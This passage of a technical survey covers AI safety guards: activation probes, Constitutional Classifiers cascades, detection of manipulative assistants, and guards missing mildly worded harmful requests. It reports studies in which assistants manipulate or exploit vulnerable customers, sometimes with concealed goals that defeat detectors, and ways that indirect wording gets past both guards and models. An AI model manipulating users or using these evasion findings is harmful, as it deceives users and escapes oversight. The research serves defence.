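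A probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations it uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Earlier work at the same company, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

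### Averaging over a window of tokens

A probe gives a score at every token, and one stray high score could stop a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train their probe on the average of the latest 16 values of *z*:

*z̄*<sub>t</sub> = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16.

Averaging *z* over the 16-token window favours steady evidence over isolated spikes. Suppose that 15 tokens have *z* = −3 and the last has *z* = 8. On its own, the last token has a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over the window is −2.3, which gives a probability of 9%. If all 16 tokens have *z* = 1, the average is also 1 and the probability is 73%. In live use, the team replaces the window with a running average, which mixes each new value into the previous average, so the system stores one number instead of 16.

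The team also had to train the probe to score every token, although the labels covered only whole exchanges. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and one later turns harmful, ordinary training counts the opening once as harmful and once as harmless, so the probe learns to score it at 50%. The team instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe currently scored highest. The probe then receives little penalty for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, as long as it scores the later part highly, but a large penalty for any high score in a harmless exchange. Averaging and weighting each made the probe better at catching attacks, and using both worked best.

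Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short harmful request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 14% of short harmful prompts but 99% of harmful requests buried in very long prompts. A 200-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only about 0.02% of the average. A running average that gave half its weight to the newest token missed only 1.7% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

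The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests first transforms the activations with a small network. It then takes a weighted average within each ten-token window, using learned weights, and uses the highest result. This makes it slightly more complex than a linear probe. It missed 3.0% of the long harmful prompts and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless ones.

### How probes compare with guards that read text

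The strongest recent result for probes comes from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, carries a memory of earlier tokens and runs on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. They trained it on about a million labelled chunks of conversation, each covering a single request, action or explanation. The probe flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge the same text. They set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

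This gap is much smaller when the task is to detect whether a conversation contains any harm. The probe flagged 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe's advantage is in locating the harmful parts, which matters if the system needs to interrupt one answer and let the next continue. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8%, against 7.2% for Kimi K3). Most of these false alarms seem to occur in conversations that contain harm elsewhere, where the probe flagged 21% of harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of the flagged chunks and found that many appeared to be harmful, so labelling errors may explain some of the false alarms.

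Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms than the probe, flagging 0.03% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions compared with the probe's 0.56%. However, Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole, while the probe could flag a session at any token. A probe can also slow the system down, even though it does very little arithmetic. When the probe shared the model's chips and the system held back each token until the probe had scored it, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users. Running the probe on its own chip reduced the loss to 0.6%.

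Probes are less flexible than guards that read text. Alfano and colleagues' probe works for one model and one policy, so changing either requires training a new probe. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) adds that a probe cannot screen a request before the model has processed it, or protect a model whose activations the operator cannot access, such as one rented from another company. Operators without that access need a separate guard.

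A probe that reads the model's internal activity works well alongside a separate guard model. Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked attempts to get past the safeguards, and found that two separate guards agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with a separate guard. This suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm. Averaging the probe's score with a small guard's caught more attacks than combining two separate guards, although the probe and the guard still share some errors.

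### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025 to stop its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden categories of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, these classifiers do not need the rules at run time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) gave the rules to a language model, which wrote harmful and harmless examples for training. They then added translations, paraphrases and other variations. Changing the rules still requires retraining the classifiers, but a model can write most of the new examples.

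The first version used one classifier to judge the request and another to judge the reply without the request. At each token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and it stopped the reply when its score passed a threshold.

In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, people found no single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions from a prototype. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version for chemical weapons alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model with only its own training. The low refusal rate depended partly on the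 narrow policy, because the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic under the prototype's broader rules.

### Judging the request and reply together

The successor, published in January 2026, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the request first, then the request together with the reply as it grows. A classifier given only the reply can't determine what an answer like "yes, about two hours" refers to, so it will miss some harmful replies or block some harmless ones. A classifier given only the request has the same problem when the purpose becomes clear only in the reply. An exchange classifier gets both texts, so it can also use the connection between them.

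Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems on computation, refusals and the rate at which paid testers found serious weaknesses. The table shows computation relative to their version of the original two-classifier design, which is set to 100.

| System | Computation | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
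| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier roughly halved both refusals and weaknesses but used 50% more computation. Testers found 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The older rate would have produced about four in 226,000 attempts, so the drop could be luck. Pooling all three later systems, which judge the request and reply together, gives 8 in 993,000 attempts, about 43% of the older rate. This is better evidence of a drop, although the systems also differ in other ways. Human testers and, more recently, an automated testing system at Anthropic have continued to find weaknesses in the company's classifiers.

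### Two stages

The two-stage cascade more than offset the extra compute, using 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A small exchange classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a second classifier that used about three times as much compute per check. If a check by the second classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage uses about 0.33 units per exchange and the second averages 0.10, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Only part of the saving came from the cascade, because the newer second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself.

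Since the first stage now accounted for most of the cost, the team replaced it with a linear probe. In the final system, the probe screens everything and escalates an exchange when its score passes a threshold. A separate classifier then judges the escalated exchange, and the system combines the two:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8, or a probability of 31%. A negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score, but only if it is fairly far below zero.

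The team ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It needed about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, and reports the 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals from the original 0.38%. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different rules and traffic. Refusals did not fall between the two-stage cascade without a probe and this system, since that cascade had refused only 0.036%.

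### Why most false alarms in the first stage do no harm

Out of a million exchanges, the probe in the final system would escalate about 55,000, and the full system would flag about 500. In at least 54,500 of the escalated exchanges, the user would still receive the reply as normal. Even if all 500 flags were wrong, only one exchange in 2,000 would be wrongly blocked. Anthropic compares escalation to referring a request to a manager instead of refusing it.

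A harmless exchange ends in a false block only if both stages get it wrong. The false-positive rate of the cascade is

(share of harmless texts that the first stage escalates) × (share of those that the second stage flags).

When the first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic and the second flags 0.9% of what it receives, both stages flag 0.05% of all traffic. The second share is usually higher than the second stage's false-positive rate on ordinary text, because the first stage sends it the harder cases. In the cascade without a probe, the first stage escalated 10% of traffic, and the second stage alone flagged 0.1% of a public set of chats. If the two stages' verdicts were independent, the cascade would have refused 0.01% of traffic, but it refused 0.036%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, and the public chats may differ from Anthropic's traffic.

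Unlike false alarms, misses add up across the stages, because a violation that the first stage passes never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 98% of violations and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Operators should therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage. Cunningham and colleagues did this in the cascade without a probe, choosing a first threshold that caught the vast majority of attacks in their internal tests.

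### Other rules for what to escalate

This protection against false blocks depends on the second stage checking every flag. Kramár and colleagues instead pass prompts with low probe scores, flag those with high scores, and send only those in between to a language model. On their test data, sending about 8% of prompts to the language model produced fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error overlap. The design saves computation on obvious violations, but if the probe wrongly gives a harmless prompt a high score, the prompt is flagged without a second check.

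Chen's cascade also escalates only uncertain cases. Its first stage, which runs on an ordinary processor, settled 123 of 130 requests and sent the other seven to a larger model on a specialised chip. This kept most requests off the specialised chip but nearly doubled the average time per request, from 22 milliseconds with the larger model alone to 42 with the cascade.

OpenAI's first stage can select texts by subject rather than by whether they seem unsafe. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall pick out texts on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then judges them against detailed rules. This lets a slow, policy-reading guard cover a large service. It works because these subjects are fairly easy to recognise, whereas manipulation can occur in a conversation about anything.

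## Detecting manipulation

Manipulative text can be about any subject and use ordinary words, and it is often warm and polite. To detect it, a guard has to judge how the text influences its reader as well as what it is about.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion. A rational persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person free to weigh them. A manipulator bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Deliberately causing a false belief is therefore one kind of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes options away instead of distorting the choice between them.

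Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, put more weight on secrecy. They describe a manipulator as pursuing a goal that the other person has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect, though they don't require every case to have every feature. The two definitions would sometimes give different labels. For example, an advertisement that plays on a fear of ageing exploits a weakness, but everyone knows its purpose is to sell something. A guard's policy would need a rule for such cases, but none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories names manipulation.

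### One sentence in two conversations

Suppose two people ask a hotel's assistant about a room, and it tells both of them, "There are only two rooms left at this price, so I'd book tonight."

In one conversation, two rooms remain, and the guest has said that she wants this hotel at the lowest price. Telling her that two rooms remain gives her a true and useful reason to hurry. In the other, forty rooms remain, and the hotel has told its assistant to close each sale before the guest can compare prices. This guest has said that he panics under time pressure and would like to ask his wife first. Telling him that two rooms remain is a lie that exploits a weakness he has disclosed.

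A guard that reads only the reply has to give both cases the same verdict. To tell them apart, it would need the earlier messages, access to the booking system, or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model, which customers never see). Even all of this would not settle every case. If two rooms were in fact left, and the assistant mentioned this because the second guest panics under pressure, the reply would be true and arguably still manipulative.

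In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the customer's own words matter. They studied assistants that push a business's preferred option on customers who disclose a vulnerability. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as the reason.

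The team then took replies that pushed an option and replaced one sentence of the customer's message with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". Two language models relabelled each reply. For 4,226 replies, the label changed between exploitative and not exploitative although the reply was identical. A detector given only the reply had to give the same answer in both cases, so it was right half the time on these. A detector also given the message was right 96.1% of the time.

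### Lists of tactics and dark patterns

The most direct way to detect manipulation is to list its tactics and look for each one. PUPPET, a list by Shen and colleagues, has 17 tactics. Some play on emotions through fear, guilt or flattery. Others apply social pressure, for example by citing an authority or what everyone else is doing. Others steer attention by presenting an option as scarce or as the default. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list in an interface that names the tactics to users during a conversation.

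Many of these tactics can look like ordinary speech. PUPPET's example of gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own perception, is "Are you sure that's really what you want?" A careful adviser might ask the same thing before someone sells a house. Even trained people find the tactics hard to tell apart. When two annotators each labeled the tactic in 98 conversation turns, they agreed 55% of the time.

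Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list. Akbulut and colleagues track eight cues, which they chose after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Their cues include false promises and turning people against an outside group, but not flattery. A reply that wins someone over with compliments would count as manipulative under PUPPET but might contain none of these eight cues.

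Another approach borrows from web design, where a dark pattern is an interface that steers users against their own interests, such as a hard-to-find cancel button. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of about 11,000 shopping sites that found dark patterns on 11% of them. DarkBench, a test from 2025, checks chatbots for conversational dark patterns. According to Akbulut and colleagues, these include sneaking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and tactics to keep users talking. Some of these are easier to find across many conversations than in one reply. A follow-up question may be helpful on its own, but it is probably a tactic to keep users talking if the assistant asks one whenever they try to leave.

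### Labelled dialogues and who wrote them

Researchers can also collect dialogues, have people label them, and train a detector on the labels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took the dialogues for *MentalManip* from 617 film scripts because they wanted human-written text. Manipulation is rare even in films, so they searched for 175 telltale phrases, such as "nobody cares about me", and trained a classifier to find more candidates. To get training data for the classifier, they first asked GPT-4 to pick out manipulative dialogues. They checked 1,378 of its picks and agreed with only 464, about a third.

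Three students then labelled each candidate, which left 4,000 usable dialogues. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.596, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 of the dialogues, or 73%. About 70% of the final collection is manipulative, which makes it an enriched test set, meaning that violations are far more common in it than in real use.

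In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students labelled conversations among several people and agreed less, with a kappa of 0.429. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. This makes sense, because a denial is only manipulative if the speaker is lying, which the transcript may not show.

Film characters and reality-television contestants do not talk like AI assistants, so newer datasets take more of their text from models. The table gives the source of each dataset's text and the agreement between its human labellers. The agreement statistics differ slightly, but in all of them 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

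| Collection | Texts | Who wrote them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 film dialogues | Screenwriters | 0.60 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | 220 reality-television dialogues | People on the programmes | 0.43 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,035 conversations seeking advice | Study participants and GPT-4o | 0.47 (which tactic) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 619,600 replies to customers | 15 models, answering scripted messages | 0.69 (whether exploitative) |

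Some collections contain only dialogue between models. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model wrote most of the 1,000 scenarios, 13 models played the assistant, GPT-4o played every user, and another version of GPT-4o scored the dialogues for 15 strategies. Such data is cheap to produce and looks like chatbot conversation, but a detector trained on it may learn how models portray manipulation and people's reactions to it.

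Modest agreement between annotators limits what any test can show. If careful annotators disagree about a quarter of the dialogues, a detector's "errors" on those dialogues may be reasonable readings. Researchers often drop disputed texts, as Jiang and colleagues did when their two labelling models disagreed. This gives cleaner scores but removes many of the cases that would be hardest for a guard to classify.

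### What detectors catch

Wang and colleagues found that language models from 2023 and early 2024 misclassified many of the manipulative film dialogues, and that training on existing datasets about toxic speech and mental health did not fix this. Emotional tone was little help in telling manipulative dialogues from harmless ones, since joy and anger were the two most common emotions in both.

Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested whether a language model could detect manipulative AI assistants. They told some assistants to lead users towards bad decisions and others to be helpful, then had them advise simulated users on eight kinds of decision, including investments and whether to report misconduct at work. The model assessed the speakers' intentions and classified each assistant as manipulative or not. It raised almost no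 false alarms but missed 73% of the malicious assistants.

The team then asked for a score from 0 to 10 and flagged every assistant that scored about 2 or higher, which cut misses to 20%. The detector had evidently picked up signs of manipulation in many of the dialogues it had passed, but not enough to answer yes. The improvement is hard to judge because the main results don't include a false-alarm rate for the version with a threshold, and 2 is low enough that an enthusiastic but honest assistant might be flagged. The team also chose 2 because it worked best in the experiment, so it might work less well on new conversations.

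Some of the misses may come from the labels rather than the detector. Pi and colleagues labelled assistants by their instructions, so a harmless reply from an assistant told to manipulate would still count as a miss. Assistants that planned their approach in advance also got lower manipulation scores, but the simulated users gave in to them more often.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2025) reports better figures. Six general-purpose models judged 401 harmful replies, some from real models and some written by experts. The models' main detection scores ranged from 71.8 to 89.7 out of 100. (The paper's summary puts the low end at 65.2%, but that score belongs to a simple classifier used for comparison.) All six models were weakest on replies that undermine a person's autonomy, catching about 71% on average, compared with about 84% for replies that risk physical injury.

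These scores are weak evidence of how a guard would perform, because the models judged only harmful replies, and a model that called everything unsafe would have caught them all. The collection also includes dangerous instructions and misinformation, which ordinary guards already check for. Small differences between categories deserve little weight, since the published averages do not quite match the results for individual models. For economic harm, for example, the paper reports an average of 75.2%, but the individual results average 73.8%.

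The most informative test of detection is Jiang and colleagues', because it includes harmless sales talk. Their detectors had to distinguish replies that pressured the customer using what they had disclosed from replies that pushed the same kind of option on its merits. Half the replies were of each kind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best trained detector, a small encoder, was right 79.3% of the time given only the reply and 83.0% given the customer's message as well. General-purpose models prompted with a question, without training on examples, averaged at most 62%.

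That gap may partly reflect how the team made its labels. Two language models labelled the replies by checking every sentence, and the trained detectors learned to reproduce those labels, whereas the untrained models answered a single question about the whole reply. Human checks support the labels, though. On 252 replies where two annotators agreed with each other, they also agreed with the labelling models 96% of the time.

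The detectors did worst when customers disclosed a real vulnerability, which is when mistakes matter most. In these cases, the best detector missed between 14% and 30% of exploitative replies from commercial models it had not seen in training, depending on the vulnerability. It missed 3% to 10% when customers said the opposite, for example that they felt calm. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because a kind reply to an anxious customer also mentions the anxiety, so it shares most of its words with a reply that exploits it. Detectors also struggled with kinds of vulnerability absent from their training. When one kind was left out, the chance that the detector would rank an exploitative reply above a harmless one fell from 84% to 73%.

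Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option when instructed to. In the nine open models, an overt instruction to push it raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was no issue. In a mixture where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, about two thirds of the detector's flags were correct, averaged across thresholds. That share would be lower if exploitation were rarer.

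### Finding out whose aim it is

An assistant may exploit a customer because the business told it to sell something, or it may do so unprompted. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell these cases apart from the reply alone. When the business gave the assistant a goal but didn't tell it to hide that goal, the detectors ranked the resulting replies above the others about 95% of the time. When the business also told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the rate fell to 61% for the models used in training and 53% for new ones, barely better than guessing. Two human annotators did little better, with 56% and 66% accuracy on a sample of 50.

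Training on several styles of instruction, including concealed ones, raised the 53% to 84%. A simpler remedy, available to a company that supplies the model, is to give its guard the system prompt as well as the conversation. Jiang and colleagues studied outside auditors, who see only the conversation, and suggest that platforms require businesses to register their commercial goals so that nobody has to infer them. This would not help if the business running the guard wants the manipulation.

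### Persuasion aimed at a ranking system

Detectors do far better when the persuasion targets a machine. Some shopping and search services use a language model to read and rank about ten listings, which gives sellers a reason to add text that argues for their own product. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) generated 1,152 such attacks. One listing, for a car hose, moved from tenth place to first with text that included a story about trying several brands and criticism of two named rivals.

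A language model scored each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices:

- appeals to authority
- claims of popularity
- urgency
- comparisons that run down competitors
- a guided story that ends in a recommendation

Two simpler checks, for unnatural strings and inflated relevance, did not improve detection of the main attacks. The system caught 89.6% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. A general safety classifier in the style of Llama Guard caught less than 1% of either kind, because nothing in the text was harmful under its rules.

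The task is easier mainly because honest product listings rarely contain arguments. They list dimensions, materials and compatible models. At least one device scored 0.8 or higher in 93% of the attacks and in only 0.9% of the honest texts. Honest advice, however, often includes arguments. Asked which of two hotels to book, a good assistant compares them, points out the drawbacks of one and ends with a recommendation. A guard that screened a chatbot's answers for the same five devices would probably flag many of the best ones.

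The attacks were also unusually easy to spot because of their length. They were typically 4,444 characters long, compared with 1,240 for honest texts, and a rule that flagged any very long text caught more than 80% of them. Yu and colleagues showed that their system used more than length, since it could still tell shortened attacks from honest texts much better than chance. At its normal threshold, though, it missed most of the shortened attacks that succeeded.

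Performance fell as the texts became more like ordinary prose. On web pages, where honest writers also explain and argue, the system caught only 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks. It caught 26% of texts that gently blended several devices, and almost none of those that listed every conceivable use for a product, a tactic that can raise a product's ranking without persuasion.

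### Whether tactics reveal the effect

Two large experiments with people in 2026 suggest that texts with more manipulative tactics often do not change readers' minds more than texts with fewer.

Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by 15.7 points on average. The team then scored every conversation on nine measures, using prompts from earlier detection studies, including MentalManip. Eight measures had essentially no correlation with the size of the belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

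The comparison slightly disadvantages the detectors because it measures the size of the belief change but not its direction, so someone who rejected the model's advice and moved away from it counts the same as someone who accepted it. The hidden goal still clearly had an effect, as participants whose assistant had a harmful goal had twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. But the measures of tactics did not show whose beliefs would change most.

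Language models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating directly. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46, though the typical error was 14 to 17 points. Part of this success may come from the person's starting rating, which the models also received, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise whatever the assistant writes.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. One group talked to a Gemini model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues. A second group talked to the same model with the hidden goal, but with instructions not to deceive and none to use manipulative cues. A third group read one-sided information cards. In the policy studies, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies with the explicit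 instructions and 8.8% without them. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people strengthened or reversed their views, or agreed to sign a petition.

More manipulation sometimes had more effect. In the health studies, for example, the explicit instructions led more people to reverse their preference between two supplements. But people changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, so appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

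Results with simulated users were very different. In Yue and colleagues' tests, simulated users resisted much less when a model's total manipulation score was higher (a correlation of −0.89). This may be partly because a language model played every user and an AI judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance. Yue and colleagues also calculated the correlation from 65 averages, each covering 200 dialogues, which removes most of the variation between individuals. That variation is much of what a detector would have to explain in the human experiments.

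A guard's manipulation score is therefore better evidence of an attempt than of its success. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it fails, because it does not respect their ability to decide for themselves. Operators who accept this can reasonably act on the tactics alone. But if they want to find the replies that change the most minds, counting appeals to fear could lead them to some of the least effective ones.

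### Whether some models need less screening

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1-sol pushed the business's preferred option in at most 2.1% of replies, while the Gemini models did so in 86% to 91% when openly told to. Good behavior in one test does not necessarily mean that a model needs less screening everywhere.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found little evidence that models that manipulate more in one setting also do so in others. They ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five simulated settings: bargaining, debate, sharing a common pool of tokens, sales and committee work. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. The model that was most manipulative in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

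With only six models, each correlation is very uncertain and would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The settings also measure different things. The sales setting measures how many of the seller's answers are false or misleading, while the token game measures how little a model contributes to the pool, which many people would call selfishness. These different definitions may explain some of the disagreement between rankings. There were no human participants, so the results concern how models behave towards other models and a scripted buyer.

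Even so, the human experiments support the same conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues tested a single model and found that its influence in any one of three areas (finance, health and policy) did not predict its influence in the other two. Results in India also usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. A model's good record with airline customers is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a lonely user or a voter, and an operator would need to test it in those settings before relaxing the guard.

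## Why guards miss indirect harm and flag harmless text

Harmful texts often sound alarming because they name weapons, drugs or victims, or state a bad aim outright. A guard trained on such texts partly learns to detect alarming language rather than harm. It can still do well on a test set in which most harmful texts sound alarming and most harmless ones don't, but it misses harmful requests that are mildly worded and flags harmless questions that use violent language.

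Lowering a guard's threshold catches more harmful requests that are mildly worded, but it also flags more harmless questions that sound violent. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect, so moving it cannot fix both problems.

### The same request in milder words

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how much mild wording matters, using 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, each worded at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without any softening. A language model wrote the two versions that the test set lacked. Two other models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and human annotators confirmed this on a sample, though they were less consistent at telling direct from blunt.

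Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a milder version. Two automated graders compared these answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344 (86%) both rated at least one answer harmful, which suggests that most of the milder requests should not have been answered either.

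Four guards then judged the requests. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that the guard missed and Gemma answered.

| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Recall on indirect requests Gemma refused | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
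|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |

The best evidence that wording matters is that guards flag indirect wording less often than blunt wording when the underlying requests are the same. The gap between refused and answered requests is harder to interpret because those are different requests, and Gemma may have answered the less serious ones. Karne found the gap in all eight categories of harm when pooling the four guards, which makes this explanation less likely, but requests can differ in seriousness within a category.

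gpt-oss-safeguard comes close to equal recall on indirect requests, but on direct ones it caught 78% of those Gemma refused and only 39% of those it answered. Loosening the thresholds helped less than one might hope. Even when the guards flagged 10% of harmless prompts, they missed more than a third of the 344 requests.

At a threshold strict enough for real use, WildGuard missed more than half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Most of this problem is not visible in a common summary measure, which is how often a guard scores a random indirect request above a random harmless prompt. WildGuard did so 96% of the time.

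### Which catches matter

Ordinary recall counts all harmful requests equally, whether or not the model would have refused them. If the guard misses a request that the model would answer, the user gets the harmful answer unless something else stops it. Flagging a request that the model would have refused doesn't change whether the user gets a harmful answer, though it may help an operator notice someone who keeps asking.

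On the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught about 80 that Gemma refused and about 14 that Gemma answered, so roughly six in seven of its catches duplicated a refusal. It flagged a much larger share of the direct requests, 77% overall, but missed about 46 of the 71 that Gemma answered. If its misses had been unrelated to Gemma's, it would have missed only about 16 of those. An operator who multiplies the model's failure rate by the guard's would therefore badly underestimate how many requests get past both.

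Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered even more of the indirect requests (482). gpt-oss-safeguard had equal recall on the indirect requests that Qwen3-32B refused and those it answered. The guard still missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when the wording was milder.

These guards checked only the request. A guard that also checks the reply might catch more, since harm that is only implied in the request may be explicit in the reply.

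Operators often run several guards, hoping one will catch what another misses. The best pair in Karne's study had 108 misses, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold was loosened to flag the same 1.8%, it had 116 misses on its own, so most of the pair's gain came from flagging more text. Karne also compared pairs that were limited to flagging 1% of harmless prompts. Under that limit, flagging a request whenever either guard did was no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone for any pair. Averaging the two guards' scores was better for only one of the 21 pairs, which had 133 misses. Combining all seven of the study's detectors, three of which used Gemma's internal activity, resulted in 184 misses.

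This is because the detectors tended to miss the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a guard, but they built both for one narrow policy and tested them on deliberate attacks.

### Changing the verdict without changing the text

Karne also looked for the cause inside Qwen3Guard. He measured the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt requests and on indirect ones, then added that difference to the activations while the guard processed other indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. The guard had originally flagged 26% of these requests. Adding a fifth of the difference raised this to 57%, adding half raised it to 91%, and adding all of it raised it to 100%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

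These blunt and indirect requests were all harmful, so the difference between them might have partly reflected harm. Karne therefore recomputed the difference from harmless prompts, also rewritten at three levels of bluntness. Adding this new difference in full to the guard's activations made it flag 96% of the harmful indirect requests, so bluntness learned from harmless text was nearly enough by itself to change the verdict. The experiment covers one guard and one way of altering its activations, so other guards may work differently.

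Detectors that use Gemma's activations did no better, and the activations help explain why. A measure of harm computed from them fell when the wording became milder, and it was lowest for the requests Gemma went on to answer. Linear probes on the activations missed the same kind of request.

### What retraining achieved and what it cost

Karne then trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, again with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. Karne also checked for false alarms on harmless prompts with indirect wording and on 250 harmless XSTest prompts that contain violent words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The last column shows average recall on 24 collections of harmful prompts not used in training.

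| Further training data | Recall on indirect requests Gemma answered | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest flagged | Recall on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
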